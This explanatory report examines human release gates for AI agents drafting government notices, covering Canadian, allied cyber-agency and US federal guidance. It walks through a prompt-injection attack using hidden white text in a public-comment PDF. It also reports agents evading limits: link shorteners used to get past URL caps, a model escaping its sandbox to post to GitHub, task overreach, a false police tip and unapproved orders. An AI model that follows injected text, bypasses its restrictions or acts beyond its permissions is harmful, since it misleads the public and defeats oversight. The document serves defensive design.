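# Human release of AI agents' official communications in government agencies

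## What a human release gate is

A human release gate is a point in a government agency's publishing process that an AI agent's output cannot pass until a named person releases it. For example, a benefits office moves the deadline for renewing a housing allowance from March 31 to April 30. An AI agent reads the decision memo, finds the web page that still shows the old date and writes a new notice, which goes into a queue. An official in the benefits program checks the date against the memo, adds a separate deadline for people who renew by post, which the draft had omitted, and releases the notice. The page changes only after the official releases it. If the official refuses, the old page stays up, and the agent can only write another draft.

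The official in this case is the reviewer, the person who checks a draft and has the authority to release, change or refuse it. An official channel is a route by which words reach people as the agency's own. The website is one, and so are email, emergency alerts, social media accounts and briefings. An agent with the right technical connections could write to any of them.

### Drafting and acting

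An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as sending or publishing, as well as write text. The model may be the same one that runs a chatbot. If a chatbot is asked to announce a new deadline, it writes a paragraph that somebody then has to copy onto the website. An agent with access to the publishing system can write the paragraph and put it on the page itself. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, written for federal public servants, makes the same distinction between generative AI, which can describe a task, and an agent, which can try to carry it out.

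The guide uses meeting scheduling to illustrate four levels of autonomy. At level 1, software suggests free times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. At level 2, the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. At level 3, the user gives a general instruction, such as "set up a meeting with these three colleagues next week," and the system schedules the meeting under permissions the user has delegated, logs its actions and notifies the user. At level 4, the system monitors the participants' availability, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and passes exceptions to a person.

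For official communications, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, the benefits notice waits for the official. At level 3, the public may read it before the official does, and at level 4, an agent might rewrite the page whenever a new memo changed a date. The level 2 example leaves open whether the software that drafts the invitation can also send it. This hardly matters for a meeting, but for a benefits deadline the strength of the human check depends largely on it.

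That power usually takes the form of a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets a person or program act on a system. FedScoop's *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a commentary on US federal policy, puts an AI system that drafts an email in one category of risk and an agent that receives credentials and sends external communications in another. The commentary's top level of authority covers agents that communicate externally without review, run code in live systems or alter important records. An email to every claimant in a region is about as hard to undo as a change to a live system.

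### The borrowed phrase "air gap"

Some people call this kind of safeguard an "air gap". In computer security, the term means that a machine has no outside network connection, so data gets in or out only when somebody carries it across. Federal technology writing uses the term the same way. Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) describes air-gapped environments as isolated enclaves into which agencies import AI models, and advises keeping the models there so that neither users' questions nor the models' answers leak out.

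An agent behind a release gate may be online all day. The benefits agent might read memos on a shared drive, search the regulations on the web and run on a model in a commercial data center. The "gap" is only that it has no route to an official channel. Officials do not appear to use "air gap" in this sense. The Canadian guidance has "draft only" as a permission level, and American officials talk about keeping a human in the loop. "Air gap" is therefore an informal label for human release, and it can mislead. A security officer who hears that an agent is air-gapped will reasonably assume that hostile text from the internet cannot reach it and that it cannot leak files, but a release gate does not guarantee either.

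### Three arrangements of different strength

Agencies and vendors can claim "human approval" for very different technical setups. In the weakest, the office tells the agent to ask before it publishes, but the agent holds the website credential and can publish without approval if it doesn't comply. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US National Security Agency and four other cyber security agencies (announced in NSA, 2026), warns that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. Outsiders can also interfere through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as an incoming email. The agent may follow these instructions as if its user had given them. The office's instruction to ask first then competes with a hidden instruction to go ahead, and the model receives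 both as text.

A confirmation prompt is stronger because it doesn't rely on the model to request approval. Ordinary software around the agent halts before the publishing step and shows a person the request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a page of technical advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a version for high-risk operations in which the software pauses the agent, gives the reviewer enough context to decide within a set time, and logs the decision and who made it. AWS also cautions that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals.

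A confirmation prompt has a weakness, because the agent already has the power to publish. Somebody can switch the prompt off or set it to approve a whole class of actions in advance. The agent may have another tool that can change the same page without triggering the prompt. And the person who sees the request is often whoever is running the agent, who may have no authority to issue a notice in the office's name. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes a case from private business in which no prompt appeared. An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database along with its backups. The company's chief executive blamed a blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation. This is one executive's account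 of an embarrassing failure, but it fits the general pattern that an agent's permissions determine how much damage it can do, whatever its guardrails.

With draft-only access, the agent can write drafts but holds no credential that can send or publish them. A person publishes, or a separate service does so after a person has recorded a release. An agent that ignores its instructions, or follows somebody else's, cannot put a notice on the website by itself, though it can still produce a bad draft that a careless reviewer releases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state the underlying principle that an agent's privileges directly determine the level of risk it can introduce. One of their examples of overly broad permission is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

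An arrangement should be called a release gate only if the agent has draft-only access and someone else controls publication. This is stricter than current guidance. The Government of Canada's guide calls for a "review/confirmation step" before most sending and publishing, which either a confirmation prompt or draft-only access could satisfy. A prompt is probably enough for a calendar invitation. A notice that changes what thousands of people must do by a certain date warrants draft-only access, because the agency needs to know that nothing went out unread, and a prompt cannot establish that.

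Labeling an agent "draft only" does not guarantee a gate either. In a hypothetical case study in the Canadian guide, an agent drafts replies to service requests and routes them to the right team. Its designers intended it only to draft, but during a surge in requests it also begins closing tickets, because certain reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved. Some clients get incomplete service. The guide then describes a better-prepared team whose agent runs in "draft only" mode and cannot change a ticket's status. This agent also triggers closures during the surge, though the team's alerts catch them. The second version is not quite consistent, because an agent that can still cause a closure has more than draft-only access, whatever the setting is called. To know whether it has a gate, an agency has to check what each permitted action triggers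 in downstream systems.

It also has to look at whose account the agent uses. An agent that runs under the reviewer's login has the reviewer's power to publish, so the two are no longer separate. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, making the broader point at a conference in October: "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

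### Why official words need a gate

Most text that a language model produces inside an agency goes to the employee who asked for it, who can notice and fix a mistake. An official notice goes to people who have good reason to take it as settled. Suppose the benefits agent had written May 30 instead of April 30. A tenant who trusted the page and renewed in mid-May would have missed the deadline. Depending on local law, the office might then have to honor the wrong date, or the tenant might lose the allowance and have to appeal.

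As the newsletter Less Clicks recounts, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay $812.02 in damages, interest and fees after its chatbot told a customer something untrue. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The ruling suggests that an organization can expect little from blaming its software. It does not establish what a benefits office would owe, because an airline is not a public authority and the law on wrong official advice varies from country to country.

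Some official texts have legal force, such as orders, formal notices, and rules that take effect on publication. Others move markets, because traders act on an interest-rate decision or a crop forecast within moments of its release. A correction an hour later does not reverse their trades.

The agency also can't control copies of the notice. News sites quote it, advice charities paste it into their leaflets, and claimants take screenshots. In *A Democracy That Uses AI Agents Needs Permission Receipts*, Tsipursky contrasts a faulty paragraph, which an organization can correct in minutes, with the aftermath of an automated system that emails thousands of people or changes public records. A web page is one of the milder cases because the agency can at least change the original, but it can't remove an email from a recipient's inbox.

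Agencies send official communications to both the public and senior officials. A briefing for a minister or an agency head may never be published and may have only a handful of readers. One of them may still sign an order based on it, and few people have the chance to catch an error. If an agency requires human release for its website but lets its agents send summaries straight to the agency head, it leaves those summaries unprotected.

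### From chat assistants to agents in 2026

Some agents already answer the public directly. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs security checks at US airports, uses one that handles about 100,000 traveler conversations a month, according to *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026). Salesforce, a business software company, says 96% of inquiries are resolved without escalation to a person. That figure doesn't measure how often the answers were right, but it does show how far such a service is from a release gate, where a person would approve each reply in advance. At more than 3,000 conversations a day, that would take a sizeable staff.

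The State Department has moved more cautiously. It began with a chat assistant, StateChat, which reached 62,000 employees in two years, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that helped pay for it. Early in 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, announced, "We're going to roll out agentic AI." The department's 2025 inventory of AI uses did not explicitly list any agents at that point, FedScoop reported in *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*. In April the work was still at "an exploration stage", Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, said in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). She wanted employees to understand that they own the actions an agent takes, and she ruled out leaving foreign policy decisions to agents.

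In July the US State Department published a playbook with plans for "agents that work together autonomously". In the playbook's example, a diplomat drafts a cable about visa policy while one agent flags relevant guidance, another checks related cables and another suggests formatting. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* goes further, opening with the claim that agents could soon draft diplomatic cables without prompting.

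As fiscal year 2027 approached, the agent State Department staff had was Beacon, an administrative helper inside Microsoft Teams for personnel matters, relocations and IT support. In MeriTalk's *State CIO Kelly Fletcher*, Fletcher graded it "a C" and asked for three months to make it an A-plus. A separate agent, still in a test environment, sorts through malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, a job that takes a person four days. Officials are checking its output against finished work to measure its error rate before staff rely on it, according to FedScoop's *State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers*.

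None of these State Department agents publishes anything to the outside world. Fletcher's larger goal for fiscal 2027 is to let employees build agents for their own workflows, which could change that faster than any central project. An employee who connects a home-made agent to a shared mailbox has chosen among an instruction, a confirmation prompt and draft-only access, quite possibly without realizing it.

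Officials elsewhere in the US government disagree about how much human involvement is practical. At the October conference, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rojas, citing cutbacks and limited contract support, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

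## What the gate protects against, and what it does not

A release gate can stop a harm only if the harm appears in a draft that must pass through the gate and the reviewer can recognize it. A wrong deadline in a benefits notice meets both conditions, but the reviewer never sees a confidential file that an employee pastes into a public chatbot. Most of the damage that an agent can do through official communications, or that someone can do by using an agent, falls between these two cases.

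### Invented facts

A language model writes by producing likely continuations of the text it has, and these can be false. Suppose the decision memo in the benefits office gives the new deadline but no telephone number. Notices usually end with one, so the agent may add a number that looks like the office's but belongs to a private household. It can invent a section number, a court ruling or an exemption in the same way.

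Human release suits this harm well because the reviewer can see the false statement and has the authority to remove it. But the reviewer has to check the statement against a source, since invented details usually look plausible. In a copyright case against the AI company Anthropic, the opposing lawyers found an error in a citation that the company's lawyers had asked its model Claude to format. The cited journal article was real, and Claude got the journal, year and link right, but it made up the title and authors, and a manual check missed the mistake, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*.

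Omissions are harder to catch. Nothing in the draft benefits notice showed that the deadline for people who renew by post was missing, so the official could notice this only if they already knew about the deadline.

### The wrong recipient

An accurate message can still do harm if it goes to the wrong person. An agent answering a claimant might pick the wrong one of two people with the same name, copy everyone on a forwarded thread, or put an internal note on the public website. OpenAI disclosed such a case in May 2026. One of its internal models got around the restrictions of its test environment and posted benchmark results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, although its instructions were to post them in an internal Slack channel (Fortune, 2026). A reviewer who read only the results might have found nothing wrong with them.

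The gate prevents messages from going to the wrong recipients if the reviewer approves the destination along with the text and the system sends only to that destination. The reviewer can't catch a wrong address if the screen shows only the body of the email. A group address can also hide the mistake because it may stand for 40 people or 40,000, so the reviewer needs to see the number of recipients.

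### Disclosure of protected information

To write a useful reply, an agent often needs material that the recipient must not see, such as another claimant's address, legal advice or a decision the agency has not announced. Once that material is in the agent's working text, some of it can end up in the draft.

A reporter at Semafor obtained a disclosure of this kind with a few emails. The reporter had received a pitch for a tech networking event from an AI public relations agent called Gaskell. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student at Manchester Metropolitan University, was behind the project, in which three people oversaw seven agents. When the reporter asked which other journalists Gaskell had contacted, it refused to answer, saying media lists were confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell sent the journalists' names and some of their email exchanges.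 Nazir said the agents don't know the difference between public and private conversation.

Semafor does not say whether anybody approved Gaskell's emails before they went out. A reviewer who read the reply containing the logs would have had a good chance of stopping it, because the names were visible. Other disclosures are harder to see, such as a hidden column in a spreadsheet or a description of an anonymous claimant that lets her neighbors identify her. A reviewer who does not know which facts are confidential will not notice when they are disclosed.

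An agent can also disclose information without drafting a message. If the benefits agent searches the web for a claimant's name and medical condition, the search company receives both. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) describes an OpenAI model that posted a researcher's GitHub access token, a kind of credential, in a public repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. A release gate on the website and outgoing mail would not have stopped that post. The agency has to restrict what the agent can read and which outside services it can contact.

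### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because the office's instructions and the documents an agent opens all reach the model as text. Developers train models to give the office's instructions priority, but a model can still follow a sentence in a document as if it were an instruction. An attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, which doesn't require an account or password at the agency. If the agency invites public comments, anyone can do this by submitting one.

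Suppose the benefits office proposes to end renewals by post and asks for comments. One comment arrives as a PDF, apparently from a tenants' group. The sender has hidden a passage in it by typing white text on the white page. In that passage, the sender instructs whoever answers the comment to confirm that postal renewals will continue until December and to give a certain web address for the forms. The sender owns the address and plans to collect claimants' bank details there.

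An official who opens the PDF sees blank space where the hidden passage is. The agent's software extracts the file's text without its color, so the model receives the visible objection and the hidden passage as continuous text. The model may ignore the hidden instructions, but if it follows them, the draft thanks the group, summarizes its objection fairly, and adds a sentence about December and a link.

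A reviewer who worked on the proposal will recognize the promise as false and refuse the draft. That prevents the harm, but the reviewer may well assume the agent made the sentence up, because the comment on the screen contains nothing about December. If the agent redrafts the reply from the same file, the sentence may come back. The file also stays in the system, where another agent may read it when compiling a summary for the minister. A reviewer on loan from another team may release the draft because it is polite and well organized.

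To find the cause, the reviewer needs to compare the text the model received with the PDF as it appears on screen. The extra passage would then be obvious. Without that comparison, a reviewer can catch the effect of the injection but has little chance of recognizing the attack.

A more careful attacker would use the hidden passage to tell the agent to omit something, such as tenants' objections, from its summary of 600 comments. Every sentence in the summary might still be true. Only someone who had read many of the comments would notice the omission, and the office is using an agent so that its staff do not have to read them all.

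The gate still makes the attack much harder, because a person must accept the draft before a stranger's words can go from a PDF into an official email. But it does not protect against instructions that take effect before a draft exists. Hidden text could direct the agent to look up other commenters' home addresses and then open a web page whose URL contains them. The request would send the addresses to the page's owner.

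Limits on the agent's web tools reduce that risk, although agents sometimes get around them. Anthropic limits the length of the web addresses that some of its tools will open, partly to block injection attacks. Several Claude models used free link shorteners to get past the limit, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

### An agent exceeding its task

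Agents also go too far when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the booking system permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval. The assistant could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD 2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. It recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

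At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on the department's website. Nobody had approved the tip before the police received it. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The tip included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description of a suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anybody.

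Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms, according to a passage from the company's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The passage appears in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

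The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the police site's records and never reached investigators. The police did not explain why it went to spam. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* recounts that Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July, after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable.

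In another test in Anthropic's report, Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports. An office that relies on telling its agent to ask first is exposed to the same mistake, because an agent trying to follow the instruction can still misjudge which click is the last one.

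Conger, Swanson and Kang report in *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* that, in the summer of 2026, agents run by OpenAI took public data from the website of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and posted it publicly on an online forum. OpenAI discovered this while reviewing hacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. Transluce, an AI research lab, had also found traces of the agents' activity on the open web and told OpenAI about them.

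OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the commission's systems, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. The information that left the site was therefore already public. Posting it is much less serious than a leak, but it could still matter to an agency, because figures posted on a forum without their date or footnotes can mislead people who trust the source.

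In a costlier incident in Gaskell's Manchester project, another of the project's agents placed a £1,426 catering order without approval and then lost its access to email. An agency faces the same risk with its suppliers, because an email can commit the agency to spending money. A gate that covers notices but not routine correspondence would let such an order through.

Draft-only access would stop an agency's agent from putting a false tip or a misplaced table on the agency's own website. It would not by itself have stopped the message in Philadelphia, because the police form required no login. An agency's research agent with unrestricted web access could send a similar message to another agency even if it could not publish on its own agency's website, so the gate must also block those outside routes.

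None of these agents published for a government agency. Anthropic and OpenAI were running their models in their own tests or research, and a student was running the agents in Manchester. The incidents don't show whether an agency's publishing agent has ever sent an official message without approval, or how often one might. Many of Anthropic's cases began with unclear or impossible tasks, and an agent that updates one date from a clear memo has less reason to improvise. But Conger and colleagues found that in every case they covered, the makers learned only afterward what their agents had done. An agency that keeps poorer records than an AI company might take even longer to find out.

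### Insiders and outsiders

A reviewer may not be able to stop every way an employee can misuse an agent. If a caseworker has the agent draft a notice that steers claimants toward a friend's business, an independent reviewer can refuse to release it. But if the caseworker puts a false date in the decision memo, the reviewer may see that the draft matches the memo and release it. The reviewer can catch the false date only by checking the memo too, for instance with the person who made the decision.

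Employees can also move information out of the agency without using an agent or an official channel. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA defends US federal networks. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, the documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only", and the uploads led to internal security alerts and a review by the Department of Homeland Security.

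CISA said that Gottumukkala had permission for "short-term and limited" use. In a letter of February 5, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked whether the reporting was accurate, which documents were involved and whether anybody had asked OpenAI to remove them (Grassley (2026)). A release gate has no bearing on a case like this, because nobody was asking to publish anything. The relevant controls are limits on which AI tools staff may use and what they may enter into them, and those limits have to apply to the head of the agency as well.

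A reviewer who wants to mislead the public can do so more easily than any other employee, because the gate gives that person the final say. The reviewer can change a correct date to a wrong one and release the notice, or keep an old, convenient figure on the website by rejecting each corrected draft. Against this, the gate only provides a record of who released or refused what, which may deter some people and will help an investigator later. Requiring a second person to agree makes the deception harder, unless the two are working together.

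The gate cannot stop forged messages from outside, because the forger never needs to enter the agency's systems. Anyone can copy an agency's logo, register a web address one letter away from the real one and email claimants about a new deadline. AI makes it easier to write the text well. A complete record of releases helps somewhat after the fact, because the press office can use it to check quickly whether a notice is genuine.

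### One error in thousands of messages

Agents make it easy to write to everyone at once, so a single mistake can reach many people. A reviewer's options for dealing with it depend on how the agent produces the messages.

Suppose the benefits office writes to 4,000 claimants about the new deadline. If the agent drafts one letter and ordinary software fills in the names and addresses, a wrong date in the draft will appear in every copy. The reviewer needs to read only one letter carefully and can stop all 4,000 by refusing to release it, but if the reviewer misses the error, every claimant will be sent the wrong date.

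The agent might instead use each claimant's file to write a separate letter. Suppose it misunderstands the rule for people who renew by post and gives the wrong date to 40 of the 4,000 claimants. The reviewer cannot read every letter, so they pick 50 at random. There is about a 60% chance (0.99^50) that all 50 are correct, in which case the reviewer would release the whole batch. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one faulty letter, the reviewer would have to read nearly 300, and would still have to recognize the error. It would be more efficient to read a few letters from each group of claimants, including those who renew by post.

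The table shows how human release affects each harm, assuming that the agent has draft-only access and the reviewer is not the person running it.

| Harm | How it arises | Effect of human release | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The model fills a gap with a plausible detail | Partly stops it | Details that nobody checks against a source, and omissions |
| Wrong recipient | The agent picks the wrong address, list or channel | Stops it if the reviewer approves the destination too | Group addresses that hide who is on them |
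| Protected information in a draft | The agent draws on files that the recipient must not see | Partly stops it | Hidden data, and facts the reviewer does not know are confidential |
| Protected information sent through other tools | The agent puts it in a web search or on an outside site | Leaves it untouched | Everything the agent's other tools allow |
| Prompt injection | An outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads | Partly stops it | Believable changes, omissions, and leaks before a draft exists |
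| Agent exceeding its task | The agent takes a shortcut or misjudges its instructions | Stops it on official channels behind the gate | Open web forms, forums and other outside services |
| Misuse by an employee who is not the reviewer | The employee misdirects the agent or falsifies its sources | Partly stops it | Drafts that match a false source |
| Misuse by the reviewer | The reviewer releases a false notice or refuses a correction | Leaves it untouched, apart from the record | Anything the reviewer can release alone |
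| Staff uploads to outside AI tools | An employee pastes in agency documents | Leaves it untouched | Whatever the employee can open and copy |
| One error in thousands of messages | The agent repeats a mistake across a mass mailing | Stops it if the reviewer catches it in the shared text; otherwise partly | Errors in a small group of individually written letters |
| Forged messages | An outsider imitates the agency | Leaves it untouched | Any forgery sent from outside the agency |

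## Deciding which messages need a person's release

If reviewers have to release every message an agent writes, they will have too little time to read any properly. Officials should therefore decide in advance which types of message can go out without individual release. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, determine when human approval is required. An agent that sorted its own output might mistake a new deadline for a routine update, and an outsider could use prompt injection to make it class a false notice as routine.

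### Five questions

1. Can the agency undo the message? What matters is whether it can put the recipients back where they were. Restoring the old text of a web page does nothing for a tenant who has already missed a deadline because of it.
2. How many people will it reach? The office should count the whole mailing. If an agent writes 4,000 separate letters from one instruction, the answer is 4,000. The threshold is a matter of judgment, and 100 recipients might be a reasonable place to start.
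3. Does it have legal or financial effect? It does if it grants or refuses something, commits the agency to spending money, or starts a clock, such as the time allowed for an appeal.
4. Does it contain protected information? The office should ask this before the agent opens the file, because by the time a draft exists the agent has already read it.
5. Does it speak for a named official? A signature counts, and so does a quotation. If the official has not agreed to the words, the agency is putting out an invented statement by a real person.

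A type of message can go out without individual release only if the agency can easily correct a mistake, few people will receive the message, and the answer to each of the last three questions is no. Scoring each answer and adding up the points would work badly, because a benefits denial letter reaches only one person, and its low score for reach would partly offset its legal effect. If officials cannot agree on an answer, the message should go to a reviewer.

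The exemption also has to limit what the agent can write. An agent that can freely compose any email labeled "appointment reminder" could include a promise of payment. Exempting edits because they are small is also risky. If an office exempts spelling corrections on its website and uses software that identifies them by the size of the edit, the software would also let through a change from "April 3" to "April 30", which adds a single character.

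### Five messages from the benefits office

The table applies the questions to five messages that the benefits office might ask an agent to draft.

| Message | Can the agency undo it? | Reach | Legal or financial effect | Protected information | Named official | Who releases it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment reminder | Yes, with a second message before the appointment | One person | None, unless missing the appointment stops a payment | Little, if it gives only a time and place | No | The appointments manager, who approves a template once |
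| Web page correction | The page, but not copies or missed deadlines | Thousands | Yes, if it changes a date, an amount or a rule | No | No | A subject expert in the benefits program |
| Press release | No | Anyone | Sometimes | There should be none | Usually, in a quotation | The press office, after the subject expert and the quoted official agree |
| Benefits denial letter | Only through a new decision or an appeal | One person | Yes | Yes | Often, as the signatory | The official with legal power to decide the claim |
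| Note to a minister | Only until the minister acts on it | A few people | Possibly, through the minister's decision | Often | Yes, the official who signs it | Its author, the policy official responsible for the subject |

In each case the person needs the authority to refuse. The FedScoop commentary *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* points out that somebody can technically satisfy a requirement for human involvement without the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. A reviewer who can only suggest changes is in that position. An agency can protect the reviewer's authority with a rule that anyone who overrules a refusal must release the message in their own name.

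The appointment reminder is the only one of the five messages that can go out without individual release. The appointments manager approves the wording once, and ordinary software fills in the claimant's name, the time and the place. The manager must be able to reject a template, for example one that threatens a penalty that is not in the rules. The exemption should not apply if the agent writes each reminder afresh, because the manager has not seen what claimants will receive. It also should not apply if claimants lose their allowance when they miss the appointment, because a wrong time can then cost them money. In that case, a benefits official should check the times against the calendar before the batch goes out.

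Someone in the benefits program should have the final say on the web page, because they know that people who renew by post have a different deadline. The web editor controls the site and can judge whether the notice is clear, but may not know about that deadline. If the subject expert refuses the draft, the old page stays up with its own wrong date. The expert therefore also needs the power to correct the text or have the page taken down. Otherwise, they will be tempted to release a doubtful correction because it looks better than the error it replaces.

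Several people need to review a press release, but only one of them should release it. The subject expert checks the facts, the quoted official approves the quotation, and a lawyer reads it if it describes a new legal duty. The press office then releases it, because it knows what else the agency is announcing that day and whether journalists have agreed to hold the story until a set time. The press office must be able to refuse, for example when the expert has not yet replied, even if the head of the agency wants the announcement out by noon.

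An error in the decision behind a denial letter is as dangerous as an error in its wording. Suppose the agent writes that a claimant's income is above the limit, but the file shows that somebody counted the same payslip twice. A communications officer would see a clear and polite letter, while the official who decides claims could open the file, find the error and reopen the case. If that official could edit the letter but not change the decision, they would have to release a letter they knew was wrong. A lawyer should approve the standard paragraphs on grounds for refusal and appeal rights, and should see any letter that departs from them.

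An AI agent drafted the note to the minister, so its "author" is the policy official who asked for the draft and would otherwise have written it. This official knows which objections the note should mention. The minister's own staff are less suitable reviewers because they are waiting for the note, and the author must be able to tell them it is not ready.

### What Canada and the six cyber security agencies recommend

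No government's rules match these five questions exactly, but the Government of Canada's guide comes close. It calls for a review step whenever an agent sends or publishes something, or otherwise changes a system's state, unless the expected impact is both "demonstrably low" and the action "trivially reversible". The word "demonstrably" means that a department that wants to skip the review must show that the impact is low.

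The denial letter fails both conditions. The web page correction is easy to undo, but changing a deadline has more than a low impact, so it needs review too. The appointment reminder has a low impact, but nobody can recall a text message, so on a strict reading it also needs review. Approving the template in advance probably meets the purpose of the rule, because an official has then seen everything except the name, time and place.

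The guide is advice to the federal public service, and it leaves other legal duties in place. It tells departments to check whether the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a separate federal instrument, applies to their project. This is the first check to make for the denial letter. The guide also recommends a legal review to identify cases where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody can fully undo its actions.

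The six-agency cyber security guidance of May 2026 has a wider audience, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. It says organizations should prevent agents from carrying out high-impact "actions or outputs" without prior human approval. The word "outputs" means the recommendation covers publishing a notice as well as actions such as deleting a database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners do not define "high impact". They ask each organization to classify its agents' actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and then choose safeguards to match.

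This leaves offices considerable discretion. The same guidance suggests that several agents might jointly approve a moderate-stakes action, with a person's approval added only for high stakes. If an office rated the web page correction as moderate, it could follow the guidance and still publish a new deadline that no person had read. Elsewhere the guidance is much stricter and advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that advice, an agent should not draft denial letters, even with a reviewer. All of this is general advice with no legal force of its own.

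### US federal rules

The main US policy on government use of AI is memo M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies to executive departments and independent regulatory agencies, so it does not cover state or city benefits offices. It also excludes AI used as part of a national security system, and its risk rules do not apply to the intelligence agencies. The memo binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who received an unreviewed letter could not rely on it alone.

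M-25-21 does not require a person to release each message. Its stricter rules apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the agency relies on the AI's output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and if the result affects people's rights or safety in a way that is legal, material, binding or significant. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, and one of them is deciding requests for critical federal benefits, including access to public housing. For these uses an agency must, among other things:

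- test the system before using it;
- write an impact assessment, which somebody outside the development team reviews;
- monitor the system and train its operators;
- provide human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases";
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document their compliance with the rules, and they must stop any high-impact use that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can exempt a small, short pilot, or waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows.

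Of the five messages, only the denial letter clearly raises the high-impact question. The agent's output is probably a principal basis for the refusal if the agent assessed the claim, but probably not if a caseworker made the decision and the agent only worded it. The other four messages will usually fall outside the high-impact category, although a web page that tells people how to apply is debatable.

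Under a later interpretation, this test depends in large part on what the reviewer does. In 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, issued guidance on AI in hiring. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that the office usually does not consider AI output a principal basis if an official with the necessary authority independently checks the supporting data, assesses the reasoning and adopts the work. The official who screens applicants has to look at the underlying record, not only the AI summary.

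This guidance covers hiring, but a benefits agency could use the same argument to claim that its denial letters aren't high-impact because an official reviews them. It would then no longer have to do the testing, impact assessment or monitoring. An official releasing 200 letters a day would be a poor substitute for those safeguards. The argument is also hard to reconcile with M-25-21, in which OMB notes that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. An agency that relies on its reviewers in this way should at least be able to show that they open the files.

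Department of Homeland Security staff may not rely solely on AI outputs to deny government benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A recent revision to the department's AI directive lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement, including outright prohibitions, as long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. The revision also narrowed the duty of human oversight from all significant or final agency decisions made with AI to only high-impact uses.

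M-25-21 does not appear to have a successor. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memo about buying language models, refers to M-25-21's requirements as still in force, and the hiring guidance applied M-25-21 in 2026.

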